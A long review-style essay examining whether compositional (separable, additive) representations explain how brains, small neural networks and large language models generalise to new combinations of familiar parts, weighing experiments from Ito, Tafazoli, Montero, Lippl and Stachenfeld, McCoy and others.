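Ito and colleagues studied people and networks on the same 64 tasks, each of which combines a logical, a sensory and a motor rule. On every trial, two stimuli appear one after the other, each made up of coloured bars and a tone. For example, under the rules "both", "red" and "left middle", the correct response is to press with the left middle finger if both stimuli are red, and with the left index finger otherwise.

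The 96 participants practised four of the tasks for half an hour before the brain scans. During the scans, they became more accurate with ten of the twelve rules as they encountered each one more often, even though every encounter was in a new combination. The other two rules were probably too easy to leave much room for improvement. The improvement is good behavioural evidence that people learn about the rules themselves and not only about whole tasks.

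The scans showed parallel codes for sensory rules mainly in visual and attention regions, for logical rules in frontal and parietal regions, and for motor rules in regions that control movement. A classifier could also decode the rules from many regions with no detectable parallel code. The analysis shows that parallel codes exist in people who can do the tasks, but it does not compare the codes of people who did well on new tasks with those of people who did badly. Badre describes earlier work that comes closer to linking codes with performance. In one experiment, classifiers trained to identify a task's components from prefrontal cortex activity transferred between familiar and new tasks, and a follow-up found that stronger codes were associated with better performance. However, greater attention could explain both the stronger codes and the better performance.

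Ito and colleagues designed two kinds of pretraining for networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. One taught single rules, such as which stimuli count as red. The other taught pairs of rules, such as pressing with the left middle finger if a stimulus is red. They then tested the networks on all 64 three-rule tasks without further training. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on the 64 tasks |
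|---|---|
| None | 23.25% |
| Single rules | 31.51% |
| Pairs of rules | 70.57% |
| Single rules, then pairs | 92.15% |

All the pretrained networks had higher parallelism scores than those without pretraining, and pretraining on pairs of rules raised the score more than pretraining on single rules. During the combined pretraining, the correlation between parallelism and accuracy on the 64 tasks was 0.88. Ito and colleagues conclude that the parallel codes directly helped the networks generalise.

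The correlation does not establish that compositional representations explain the success, because anything that improves steadily during training would correlate with accuracy. Pretraining also taught the networks what the rules mean. A network that has never encountered the rule "red" cannot follow it, however its representations are arranged, so the score of 23.25% reflects rules the network had not encountered. Combined pretraining also raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points over pretraining on pairs alone without significantly raising the parallelism score, so the parallelism score leaves out something that matters for success.

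In a fairer comparison, the researchers trained all the networks on four of the three-rule tasks, which together included all twelve rules, as they had done with people. Networks without pretraining then reached 94.37% on the practised tasks but only 28.79% on new ones, compared with 57.97% after pretraining on single rules and 86.79% after pretraining on pairs. But the four tasks had no rules in common. Like the diagonal of the three-by-three grid, they covered every rule without connecting one task's rules to another's, and the pairs supplied those missing links. An explanation based on how the training tasks were arranged therefore fits the benefit of pretraining at least as well as one based on compositional representations.

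Pretraining was not essential. Networks trained directly on 60 of the 64 tasks scored 96.02% on the remaining four, although they needed up to 4.23 times as many examples in total. Networks pretrained on pairs first and single rules second performed at chance on the three-rule tasks, so the order of pretraining also mattered. Since both orders use the same material, comparing their parallelism scores would help test whether the representations account for the difference.

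Ito and colleagues found another similarity between the networks and the brain. In a version with three hidden layers, the sensory codes were most parallel in the first layer, the logical codes in the second and the motor codes in the last two. The brain scans showed the same progression from sensory to motor regions. This makes the networks more credible models of the brain, but it is not evidence that the codes cause generalisation in either.

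### Shared codes in monkeys

In single-neuron recordings by Tafazoli and colleagues, published in *Nature*, the prefrontal cortex had a shared code for colour in two colour tasks that required eye movements along different axes. The classifier was unlikely to be detecting the planned direction instead of colour, even though red called for a rightward movement and green for a leftward one in both tasks. The shared colour code appeared 65 to 84 milliseconds after the stimulus, while information about the response appeared only after 115 to 133 milliseconds. The result also held with additional controls for movement.

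The experiment's main contribution is evidence that the brain uses the shared colour code. On trials where this code was stronger, the code for the response was also stronger shortly afterwards, but only for the axis that the current task required. The brain therefore seems to turn one colour code into different movements depending on the task, much as the network in the grid example connects one shape code to different fingers.

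A flashing screen signalled each change of task, but the monkeys had to work out from their rewards which task came next. When they went from the shape task to the other colour task, and then to the colour task on the same axis as the shape task, the accuracy of the shared colour readout rose from 64% to 69% as they discovered this last task. The accuracy of the shape readout fell from 53% to 49%, about chance. However, when the monkeys returned to the colour task without a shape task in between, their performance improved over the block while the colour readout stayed at 62% to 63%. Changes in the shared code therefore cannot explain all the changes in behaviour.

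None of this tests performance on new combinations. The monkeys had trained for 36 and 60 months, and the researchers never gave them the fourth possible task, judging shape and responding on the second axis. The last task the monkeys learned, judging colour and responding on the first axis, did combine two parts they already knew. But the recordings began only once the monkeys could regularly complete at least five blocks of trials a day, so the recordings do not show what happened when the combination was new. Tafazoli and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether shared codes speed up the learning of new tasks.

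The experiment also provides no evidence about how training environments affect representations, because both monkeys learned the same three tasks. Those tasks make up 75% of the possible combinations and form a connected chain, so shared codes would be expected whether richness or connectivity produces them. To find out which matters, researchers would have to train other animals on different sets of tasks.

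Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues (2026) later did test new combinations, in *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex*. They trained two monkeys to trace simple shapes on a touchscreen, and each monkey developed its own characteristic stroke for each shape. The monkeys then traced complex figures they had never seen. More than 74% of each monkey's strokes matched its own repertoire, and fewer than 21% matched the other monkey's. Schenkman (2026) reports in *Cortical area remixes macaques’ knowledge blocks to solve new problems* that the monkeys succeeded on the first attempt.

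Tian and colleagues recorded from eight frontal regions and found the expected codes in only one, the ventral premotor cortex. While a monkey planned a stroke, activity there was largely the same across sizes and positions, and it recurred when the stroke was part of a larger figure. The study links reusable codes to success on new combinations in the same animals, which the experiment on colour and shape could not do. But the parts are movements rather than rules, so it is less clear whether the result extends to task factors such as "attend to shape".

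### From correlation to cause

Measured against the three requirements, the evidence is uneven:

| Experiment | Codes accompany success | Codes used in the computation | Codes changed on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks on module tasks | Yes, very closely | Not tested | No |
| Image generators | Partly | Not tested | No |
| People following three rules | Codes present, no comparison with failure | Not tested | No |
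| Networks pretrained on rules | Mostly | Not tested | No, pretraining also taught the rules |
| Monkeys judging colour and shape | Partly, on practised tasks | Indirect evidence from single trials | No |
| Monkeys drawing figures | Codes present for new figures | Not tested | No |

All six results therefore show only a correlation between the codes and success. Some of the experiments changed the training tasks or the size of the network, but each of those changes could have affected success independently of the codes.

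Other experiments provide better evidence that networks use compositional representations. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (2025) describes a recurrent network that learned three tasks in sequence. Two required an immediate response to a stimulus, either in the same direction or in the opposite one, and the third required remembering a direction and then responding in it. The researchers then froze the recurrent network and introduced a fourth task, which required remembering a direction and responding in the opposite one. Only a separate part of the system, which selects a context for each stage of a task, could still learn. Accuracy reached about 83% within 40 trials on average. Since the recurrent weights could not change, the system must have reused computations it already had, combining the memory stage of one task with the opposite response of another. But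 the researchers had designed the system to use these contexts, and it still needed practice on the new task, so the result may not apply to a plain network that succeeds on its first attempt.

The arithmetic transformers of Zhang, Lin and colleagues come closer to meeting the requirements in an ordinary network. The network that generalised computed the first step separately, while the one that had learned whole pairs of operations did not. Success was therefore linked to a difference in how the networks compute, but they also started from different initial weights, which might have had other effects.

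Researchers could test the remaining requirement by taking a network that fails on "shape with middle finger" and replacing its activity on that task with the activity predicted by an additive code, without changing the weights. If the network then answered correctly, the lack of a separate code would have caused its original failure. If it still failed, the problem would be how the later layers use the code.

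## The case that compositional representations are not enough

Researchers can test whether separate codes for each factor are enough for a network to generalize by supplying those codes directly. They give the network an input in which every factor has its own units, train it on some combinations of factors and test it on the rest. In several experiments the network failed on the new combinations, although the input specified each one correctly.

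### Disentangled codes and missing combinations

Machine-learning researchers call a representation *disentangled* if it keeps the factors of an image apart, ideally with one unit for each. Several had proposed by 2018 that such representations would help networks with new combinations. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this with variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a few numbers (ten in this case) and then redraw it from those numbers. Each picture showed one shape, which varied in type, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The researchers left pictures out of training in three ways:

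- **One small cell.** They divided each factor into three ranges, which gives 243 cells, and left out a single cell of ellipses in the bottom-right corner.
- **A whole block.** They left out every square in the right half of the picture, about a sixth of all the pictures. Squares still appeared on the left, and other shapes on the right.
- **A range of one factor.** They left out everything on the right, which tests extrapolation and not recombination.

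Six versions of the autoencoder, trained under different pressures to disentangle, produced codes that ranged from heavily mixed to fairly separate. All six could redraw the missing cell and none could redraw the missing block, so the degree of disentanglement made no difference to success, though it did affect the kind of mistake. Networks with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while those with more separate codes drew a different shape that they had seen in that place. The pattern was the same for computer-generated scenes with six factors.

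The block test seems fair because its training set is a good environment by the standards of both the richness view and the arrangement view. The set includes every shape and every position, links them all through shared values, and contains about five sixths of the combinations.

Imperfect codes could still explain the failure, since none of the autoencoders separated the factors completely. Montero and colleagues therefore removed the encoder, which compresses the picture, and gave the decoder the true value of each factor. The decoder's overall error was lower, but it still could not draw the missing combination.

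*Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) is a follow-up on the stage at which the autoencoders fail. It used a task that strongly encourages separate codes, in which the network redraws one picture with a single property taken from another. Typical networks scored above 0.95 out of 1 for disentanglement. Yet when they were shown squares on the right, their internal codes were wrongly shifted towards those for combinations seen in training. Networks trained only to report the true factor values made the same kind of error.

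A representation can therefore be almost perfectly separate for the trained combinations but not for the new ones. This partly supports the representational explanation, because the autoencoders lacked a separate code for the new combinations. The decoder that received the true values is better evidence that compositional representations are not enough, since its input was correct for every combination.

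The follow-up also found that the networks could redraw new pairings of floor colour and wall colour, or of an object's shape and the background colour. In these cases each factor controls its own part of the picture, whereas shape and position jointly determine the same pixels. A pixel near the edge of a square, for example, may be white or black depending on both. Montero and colleagues conclude that the networks succeed when they do not have to learn how the factors interact. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the floor-and-wall test left out about 6% of the combinations and the corresponding test of shape and colour left out at least 10%, but a difference that small seems unlikely to explain the contrast in results.

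*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) describes the related explanation that these networks do not divide a picture into its parts and so cannot change one property of a part on its own.

### How later layers undo the separation

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler task to examine what happens inside a decoder with perfect inputs. A network receives x and y coordinates through separate units and has to draw a blurred dot at that location. Training leaves out all the dots in a square region, either in the centre of the picture or in a corner, but still includes every x value and every y value.

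The researchers encoded the coordinates in several ways, such as with one unit whose activity rises with x or a row of units that each respond to a narrow range of x. The networks failed in the missing region with every encoding, typically drawing several bumps instead of one.

The misplaced bumps followed a pattern. When a network had to draw a bump at a new location (x, y), its output was roughly

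output(x, y) ≈ output(x, average **y**) + output(average **x**, y),

where "average" means the average of the input codes seen in training. The network in effect blended trained pictures that had the right x with trained pictures that had the right y. The bumps therefore lined up with the correct column or the correct row, but the network had not learned to put one bump where the two cross. It treated a stored picture as relevant if it matched on x *or* y, whereas the task requires x *and* y. Liang and colleagues call this memorisation, because the network builds its answer from whole training pictures and not from the two factors.

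They then followed the two coordinates through the layers. Let **j**ₓ be the change in a layer's activity when x increases slightly, and **j**ᵧ the change when y does. Their measure of separation is

F = 1 − |**j**ₓ · **j**ᵧ| / (‖**j**ₓ‖² + ‖**j**ᵧ‖²),

which is 1 if the two changes are perpendicular and 0.5 if they are identical. F fell in the deeper layers, as did the accuracy with which a linear readout recovered x and y. The activity also became increasingly distorted in the missing region.

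The task does not require this decline, because moving a bump sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels of a correct picture in perpendicular ways, so correct outputs would give an F of 1 except near the edges. Liang and colleagues suggest that each layer stretches its representation to fit training data with a hole in the middle, which mixes the coordinates. The decline was fairly gradual in most networks, so "remixing" describes it better than a sudden loss of the separate codes.

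Two changes restored generalisation. In one, the researchers changed the architecture to give every x value and every y value its own grid of weights, the same size as the picture, and added penalties that favoured simple patterns in these grids. The grids came to resemble stripes, running one way for x and the other way for y. Without the penalties, this architecture had the lowest error on trained locations and the highest on new ones. Penalising the number of patterns per grid helped only slightly by itself. Penalising the variation within each pattern helped much more but raised the error on trained locations. Using both penalties worked best.

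Liang and colleagues also changed the data, adding pictures of single stripes that each showed one value of x or y, with the other coordinate marked as absent. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at new locations, which is the sum of two stripes. After the researchers added some bumps from outside the missing region, it drew proper bumps inside the region too. With bumps alone, the number of training pictures needed for 90% accuracy grew as the cube of the picture's width, so doubling the width required eight times as many. With stripes added, the number grew in proportion to the width.

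The networks that failed and those that succeeded all received the coordinates separately, so separate inputs cannot explain the difference. But the remedies give the network a lot of help. A stripe shows one factor in isolation, which ordinary environments rarely do, and the special architecture reserves a picture-sized grid for each value. The researchers call the task a toy and do not claim the remedies would work for realistic images.

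### What a fixed separable code can compute

The bump networks failed at a task that they could learn with suitable help. For other tasks, some networks cannot generalise at all, however good their codes. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove this for networks with fixed representations, as in lazy learning. The answer of such a network to a new input is a weighted sum of the input's similarities K to the training examples:

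f(new) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(new, exampleᵢ).

Suppose each input has two parts, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. Let it be κ₁ if they share one part and κ₀ if they share none. A new combination (p, q) shares both parts with no training example, so

f(p, q) = κ₀ Σ aᵢ + (κ₁ − κ₀) Σ aᵢ [examples with p] + (κ₁ − κ₀) Σ aᵢ [examples with q].

The first term is a constant, the second depends only on p and the third only on q. The answer to any new pair is therefore one number for p plus one number for q. If inputs have three or more parts, the network can also add numbers for smaller combinations that occurred in training, such as pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this restriction *conjunction-wise additivity*.

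Addition fits the restriction. Suppose two symbols each stand for a hidden whole number from −4 to 4, and the correct answer is their sum. Training consists of the 17 pairs in which at least one symbol stands for zero. From the pair (3, 0) the network can learn that one symbol contributes 3, and from (0, 2) that another contributes 2. For the new pair (3, 2), it adds these contributions and gets 5.

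A task about relations can break the restriction. Suppose six items belong to two classes, A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other, and the network has to judge whether two items belong to the same class. It learns that A matches B, B matches C, D matches E and E matches F, but B does not match E. These facts imply the answers for four new pairs. If a positive output means "same", and u and v are the numbers for the first and second items, the network needs

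- u(A) + v(C) > 0 and u(D) + v(F) > 0, because these pairs match,
- u(A) + v(F) < 0 and u(D) + v(C) < 0, because these do not.

The first two sums add up to u(A) + u(D) + v(C) + v(F), which must be positive. The last two add up to the same total, which must be negative, so no values of u and v work. This is true even though the network can learn every training pair and its code for each item is completely separate.

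Under this restriction, a network can still do some tasks that look like reasoning. It can judge which of two items ranks higher by giving each item a rank and subtracting. The tasks in Zhang and colleagues' grid also seem possible. To score "left middle finger", the network can add a number for "left", based on the sensory cue and the relevant feature, to a number for the middle finger, based on the motor cue. It can learn both numbers from other cells of the grid. A network with fixed codes could therefore succeed on the ninth cell in principle, but it might still learn the wrong numbers.

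### Failures that come from the training data

Lippl and Stachenfeld identify two ways this happens, one of which they call a *memorisation leak*. Most networks represent each particular pair to some degree, as well as its separate parts. Let S be the share of the representation that belongs to each part, which leaves 1 − 2S for the pair. If S is 0.4, the pair has 0.2. In the addition task, training on (3, 0) then attributes 2 of the 3 to the symbol and 1 to the pair, and training on (0, 2) attributes 1.33 to the symbol and 0.67 to the pair. For the new pair (3, 2), the network has only the symbols' contributions, so it answers 3.33 instead of 5.

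In general, the network multiplies the correct answer by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is the number of symbol values that training pairs with every partner. With p = 1 and S = 0.4, m is 0.67. With p = 3, it rises to 0.86, so a richer training set reduces the leak. Only a code with no activity specific to pairs (S = 0.5) removes it.

Convolutional networks that added pairs of handwritten digits showed the same compression. It was stronger when the digits were closer together in the picture, which made the internal code more conjunctive, and weaker with larger training sets. Depth may also make the code more conjunctive. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that in a very deep random network with ReLU units, the share S shrinks towards zero, leaving a code that distinguishes only whole combinations. Inputs that represent each component separately can therefore produce a conjunctive code before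 any training.

The other problem is a *shortcut*, a pattern in the training data that lets a network get answers right without learning the intended rule. In one task, a context cue determines which of two features decides the category. Each feature has six values, three for each category. The hardest version leaves out of training every case in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. That leaves 27 cases in each context, of which 18 belong to category 1 in the first context and 18 belong to category 2 in the second. A network can therefore get two thirds of the training cases right from the context alone and memorise the rest.

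This strategy gives the wrong answer on every held-out case. Networks with fixed codes scored either 100% or 0% on these cases, depending on how strongly they represented context-feature pairs relative to single parts. When fewer combinations were missing, the context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, and a much wider range of codes succeeded. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers all scored below chance on the hardest version and above chance on the easier ones. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity to small choices could explain why studies of disentanglement have reached different conclusions.

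Feature learning overcomes one of these limits but not the others. Networks that started from very small weights solved the relational task with the six items, while the same kind of network failed when started from large weights. On the context task, however, feature-learning networks learned the same shortcut. Changing the representation during training lets a network compute more, but misleading data can still lead it to the wrong solution.

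The theory is exact only for fixed codes in which similarity depends solely on the number of shared parts. The convolutional networks changed their codes during training, so their results matched its predictions in direction but not in size. Lippl and Stachenfeld also examined 1,800 disentangled autoencoders trained on pictures of simple shapes. None solved the relational task systematically, and their average behaviour was mostly additive, but S did not predict the size of their errors. The theory therefore seems more reliable for predicting which tasks are possible than how well a particular network will perform.

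### When the variables are known but interact

Schwarcz (2026), in *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, asks whether anything still prevents generalisation once all the relevant variables are known. The answer depends on how much information is in the interactions between those variables.

For example, suppose two hidden switches are each on or off with equal probability. One sensor reports whether the switches differ, and another reports whether switch 2 is on. Each sensor is right 90% of the time. If the sensors report "different" and "on", the probability that switch 1 is off is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An observer who considers each switch separately would still put this probability at 0.5, because averaged over both states of switch 2, the first sensor is equally likely to report "different" whether switch 1 is on or off.

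*Factorization regret* is the distance between the two beliefs about the variable that matters for the task:

FR = D_KL(joint belief ‖ separate belief),

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the example it is about 0.32 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to know switch 1 for certain.

Schwarcz built an artificial environment in which several hidden variables jointly produce noisy observations, and trained recurrent networks to infer one of them from the observations and a description of how the variables interact. A fully trained network was about as accurate as ideal joint inference. An echo state network, which has fixed random recurrent connections and a trained readout, was only as accurate as an observer who treats the variables separately. The echo state network was optimal with a single variable, so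 poor memory does not explain its errors with two.

The echo state network was also confidently wrong in a substantial share of trials, with the probability it gave to the correct answer falling below chance as evidence accumulated. This resembles Lippl and Stachenfeld's result, in that a trained readout on fixed features treated the variables as if they contributed separately. The parallel is informal because their theorem does not cover networks that process sequences.

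In a further experiment, Schwarcz had the network learn the interactions itself. Its architecture learns a vector for each variable and computes the interaction of any two variables from their vectors. During training, a set of test variables never occurred together, and the network never had to report their values. The test used only variables from this set. Accuracy on these new combinations rose during training, so a network can learn how variables interact and apply this to pairs it has never encountered.

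The obstacle comes partly from the design, since Schwarcz based the observations on "exclusive or", where each variable is especially uninformative on its own. Schwarcz also assumes that the network already has the relevant variables. The experiments show that interactions between variables can be a serious obstacle, but not how often this happens in ordinary tasks.

### Can the explanation be rescued?

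Defenders of compositional representations can accept all these results and reply that a code can explain success only if it survives through every layer the answer depends on, which separate inputs do not guarantee. In the bump task the code did not survive, and the networks failed. In a network trained on stripes and bumps, the representations stayed much smoother in the missing region, and the network succeeded. The results of Redhardt and colleagues also fit this reply, since the networks that generalised badly lost their code for the modules in deeper layers.

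Defenders can also reply that the rest of the network has to combine the codes in the right way. Wiedemer and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They compared the drawing network that failed on new pairs of figures with a second network that had the same inputs and about the same number of parameters. The second network drew each figure separately and then overlaid the two drawings, using a built-in rule that lets one figure cover the other. The table gives the R² of each network's drawings, which is negative when they are less accurate than the average picture.

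| Network | Combinations like those in training | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One undivided network | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Separate drawings, then overlaid | 0.957 | 0.951 |

The undivided network could represent the task, because it reached an R² of 0.931 over all combinations when it trained on a random sample of them. But nothing constrained it to combine the figures correctly outside its training set. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a network with the correct combination rule will generalise if it fits the training data perfectly and the data show enough of each part. For overlapping figures, this means that every pixel of the figure behind must be visible in some training picture. When they narrowed the training set so that some parts always stayed hidden, R² over all combinations fell to 0.589.

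A third reply is that the claim applies only to tasks that suit additive combination. No fixed separable code could have solved the relational task with six items, so failure on that task is weak evidence about whether such codes explain success at tasks like addition.

These replies are persuasive, but they change the explanation. The original claim was that a network succeeds on new combinations because its representation is compositional. Now the network is said to succeed because it codes the parts separately, keeps them separate for as long as necessary, and combines them by a rule that suits the task. This explanation involves the whole computation, not just the representation, and it fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks with similar cue codes can differ greatly in accuracy on new tasks.

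The broader claim would be untestable if researchers could attribute every failure to some later layer that lost the code or used it wrongly. It remains testable if they specify the combination rule and the necessary training data in advance, as Wiedemer and colleagues do, or work out beforehand which tasks a given code can support, as Lippl and Stachenfeld do. The field has not settled the matter, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship between disentanglement and compositional generalisation as unclear.

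### Success without separable codes

In their 2021 study, Montero and colleagues suggest that separate codes might be necessary even if they are not sufficient, and that networks may also need a mechanism that binds the codes together while keeping them independent. Alternatively, they suggest that a rich enough training environment might make separate codes unnecessary.

The main theoretical support for the claim that compositional representations are necessary comes from *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, which proves that codes must be additive, with perpendicular directions for different factors. The proof assumes that a linear readout trained on *any* permitted set of combinations classifies all the others correctly and gives the same probabilities whichever set it was trained on. With three two-valued factors, for example,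 the permitted sets could be all those containing five of the eight combinations. A network can succeed after training on one particular set without meeting these conditions, so the theorem does not show that every successful network has additive codes.

There is some evidence that networks can handle new combinations without compositional representations. Autoencoders with mixed codes redrew the combinations that Montero and colleagues left out of training at least as well as those with more separate codes. But these were less than half a percent of all combinations, and the training set included very similar pictures on all sides of them, so the networks could succeed by interpolating. Montero and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of artificial languages, in which networks with mixed and with separate representations both handled new combinations if the training set was rich enough. The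 plain network of Zhang and colleagues is a weaker example, because cue sensitivity is too crude a measure to rule out separate codes in it.

The clearest case is the feature-learning network that solved Lippl and Stachenfeld's relational task. Its hidden units specialised in *combinations* of classes. One unit might respond when both items are among A, B and C. Because the same unit responds to the trained pairs (A, B) and (B, C), it also responds to the new pair (A, C).

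An idealised version has one unit for each of the four combinations of classes, with each unit equally active for its own combination. This hidden code is fully conjunctive. Switching the class of the first item changes different units depending on the class of the second, so the parallelism score is 0 and cross-condition generalisation is at chance. The additive fit has an R² of 0.67, no better than the average for random vectors on a two-by-two grid. A network can therefore generalise to new pairs of items using a hidden layer that does not code the two classes separately.

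This example has two limits. The network received each item through separate units, so its input was still compositional. Also, although the pairs of items were new, every combination of classes had occurred in training. A conjunctive code can succeed when a new combination belongs to a familiar type. In the ninth cell of the task grid, however, the pairing of the shape cue with the middle-finger cue is itself new, so a unit that responds only to trained pairings of cues would be inactive.

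## Whether the findings carry over to large pretrained models

A correct answer on the ninth cell of the task grid is informative because researchers know which cells the network was trained on. Large language models learn from vast and uneven collections of text, whose contents developers often do not disclose. When such a model handles a combination that looks new, that combination may have appeared many times in its training data. A failure may arise because one of the parts appeared too rarely, or always with the same other parts.

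The standard tests are less reliable for large models when what they saw in pretraining is unknown. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) argue that tests like the "walk twice" commands suit networks trained from scratch, because many of these tests use simplified English that large models have probably already been trained on. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) cite a case where pretrained models easily handled a sentence structure withheld from a test's training set, but had already seen that structure during pretraining.

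The factors are uncertain in language models too. Zhang and colleagues defined the cues in their grid, but someone studying a language model has to guess which factors it distinguishes. If a search for separate codes fails, the guess may have been wrong.

### Replacing a model's codes with a formula

McCoy and colleagues tested such guesses by asking whether an explicit formula could reproduce a network's codes. A plain sum of word vectors would not work, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same code. Their formula therefore combines the vector for each word, **f**, with a vector for its position, **r**, before adding:

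**E** = W(**f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂ + …) + **b**.

The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in **f** by every number in **r**. W then stretches and rotates the result, and **b** shifts it. If "cats" is (2, 1), the subject position (1, 0) and the object position (0, 1), then "cats" contributes (2, 0, 1, 0) as a subject and (0, 2, 0, 1) as an object.

This is a linearly factored representation, with each position as a factor. It is also systematic in a further way, because both vectors for "cats" come from the same **f**. But the two vectors can be perpendicular, as they are here, so a code can fit the formula and still fail the cross-condition test for word identity.

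The researchers first trained small networks of four designs to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They fitted the formula to each network's codes, replaced the real codes with the fitted ones, and ran the rest of the network to produce its output. When the formula described a letter's position by its distance from both ends of the list, the output was entirely correct 97.3% of the time for the worst combination of design and task, and more than 99% of the time for the others.

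Different simpler formulas worked for different tasks. Counting positions from the start generally suited networks that copied lists, and counting from the end suited those that reversed them. A formula without any positions worked well for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, since the original order is irrelevant to that task. The task shaped these codes, but each network learned only one task, so the experiment does not show how tasks overlap.

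In the seven large language models, McCoy and colleagues examined the code for the full stop after a list or sentence, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding words from it. The fitted codes worked about as well as the real ones, and better for complex sentences. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reconstruction was 71% accurate from the real codes and 96% accurate from the fitted ones. The researchers attribute the improvement to the fitted codes removing noise, because the model follows the formula only approximately.

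A separate network might read information that the language model ignores, so the researchers ran a stricter test, only on GPT-OSS. They gave it six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar, replaced its codes for the problem at every layer, and let it answer. Its average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task. This required positions specific to each task, such as "adjective that modifies the object", and a code for each word that included information about the words before it.

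They could also edit one part of a code. In the problem −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vector for 3 in its position and added the vector for 8 in the same position, and GPT-OSS usually answered −34 instead of −14. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they edited the code so that "polite" described the economists, and the model responded as if the sentence itself had been changed. Across 31 kinds of edit, it gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. These results are causal evidence that a large model uses these codes. Most of the studies of small networks lack such evidence.

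### Codes for combinations already met

McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without some pairs of word and position, such as C as the third letter, to check that a network did not store each pair as a unit. If it did, the formula would have no basis for predicting the codes for the missing pairs. When a list had three withheld pairs, guessing the order of the three letters would succeed one time in six. The formula did much better than that for nearly all the networks, but not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

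However, the researchers withheld these pairs only from the formula, and the networks had still been trained on them. The result is good evidence that networks encode familiar pairs systematically, but it doesn't show how they would encode unfamiliar ones.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that this gap could explain why networks with compositional codes often fail on new combinations. A network may develop such codes only for the combinations in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early method that stores a separate vector for each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" reportedly gives roughly the vector for "queen". But if "queen" had been missing from the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place.

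A language model computes its codes with weights that many inputs share, unlike a table of this kind, so the illustration shows only that the proposal is coherent. The autoencoders of Montero and colleagues provide better support, since their codes were separate for trained combinations but not for new ones. The proposal is untested in large models. Two of the seven models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, have public training data, so researchers could search it for rare or missing pairs and check whether the formula also fits the models' codes for those pairs.

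### When codes and answers disagree

Dhar and colleagues compared what language models encode about phrases such as "red car" with the models' answers to questions about those phrases. They tested a base, an instruction-tuned and a larger version of each of four model families (Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2). In the first test, the models judged whether adding an adjective preserves an inference. Someone who set a new record did set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. In the second, they judged whether an adjective carries over to a broader category, as it does from a red car to a red vehicle but not from a small elephant to a small animal. The third tested whether they classed a trench coat, but not a turncoat, as a coat.

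Scores differed widely between versions. On the first test, the smaller Llama 2 model scored 77.97 out of 100 before instruction tuning and 18.01 after. Yet linear readouts fitted to the models' internal activity predicted the correct answers to the first two tests better than chance and about equally well for all versions. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but do not consistently use it.

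Both halves of this conclusion are open to doubt. Five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33 on the second test. A model gets this weighted F1 score if it gives the same answer to every question and each of the two possible answers is correct half the time. Those models probably did that, in which case their scores are little evidence about composition.

The readouts predicted the answer to each question, not the adjective or the noun, so they can't show that the models encode the two separately. A readout could do quite well on the first test just by detecting words like "alleged". The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use the decoded information. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

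### Teaching a finished model new skills

When researchers don't know what a model's training covered, they can teach it something that the training cannot have included. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 24 functions that transform text strings. The problems identified the functions only by labels, without defining them. The model's earlier training may well have included similar operations, but not these labels or their combinations.

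Their theory treats a written solution as the product of reusable modules. Some modules are skills, such as a single string operation, and others are routing mechanisms that determine which earlier results feed into the next step. Under the theory, the modules can be identified from the solutions if different choices of module have different visible effects, each choice has a cue in the text that depends only on it, and no two hidden choices have exactly the same connections to the rest of the structure.

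Even then, the modules may not combine correctly in a new problem. The second theorem requires a *local witness*, meaning that every local arrangement of modules in the new problem must have occurred in training. This is a stronger requirement than coverage. For a chain of three steps, it might be enough for one training problem to include the first two steps together and another to include the last two together. If a network had to combine the two cues of the ninth grid cell directly, the theorem would not guarantee success, because that pair never occurred in training.

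Kong and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitated correct worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempted each problem several times, and a program rewarded correct final answers. They argue that imitation leaves the modules entangled, because a standard solution presents each module in its usual setting, while repeated attempts vary the setting. Suppose a useful step occurs in a share q of the attempts and raises the chance of success by Δ. Its share among successful attempts is then higher by

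q(1 − q)Δ / P(success).

For example, suppose 20% of attempts include the step, and attempts succeed 60% of the time with it and 30% of the time without it. Then 36% of all attempts succeed, and a third of those include the step. Rewarding success therefore makes the step more common, but only if some attempts already include it.

After imitating solutions to three-step problems, the model solved 4.8% of new four-step problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 14.8% when it used single skills and to 42.6% when it used three-step problems. In Ito and colleagues' small networks, training on pairs of rules had a similar advantage over training on single rules.

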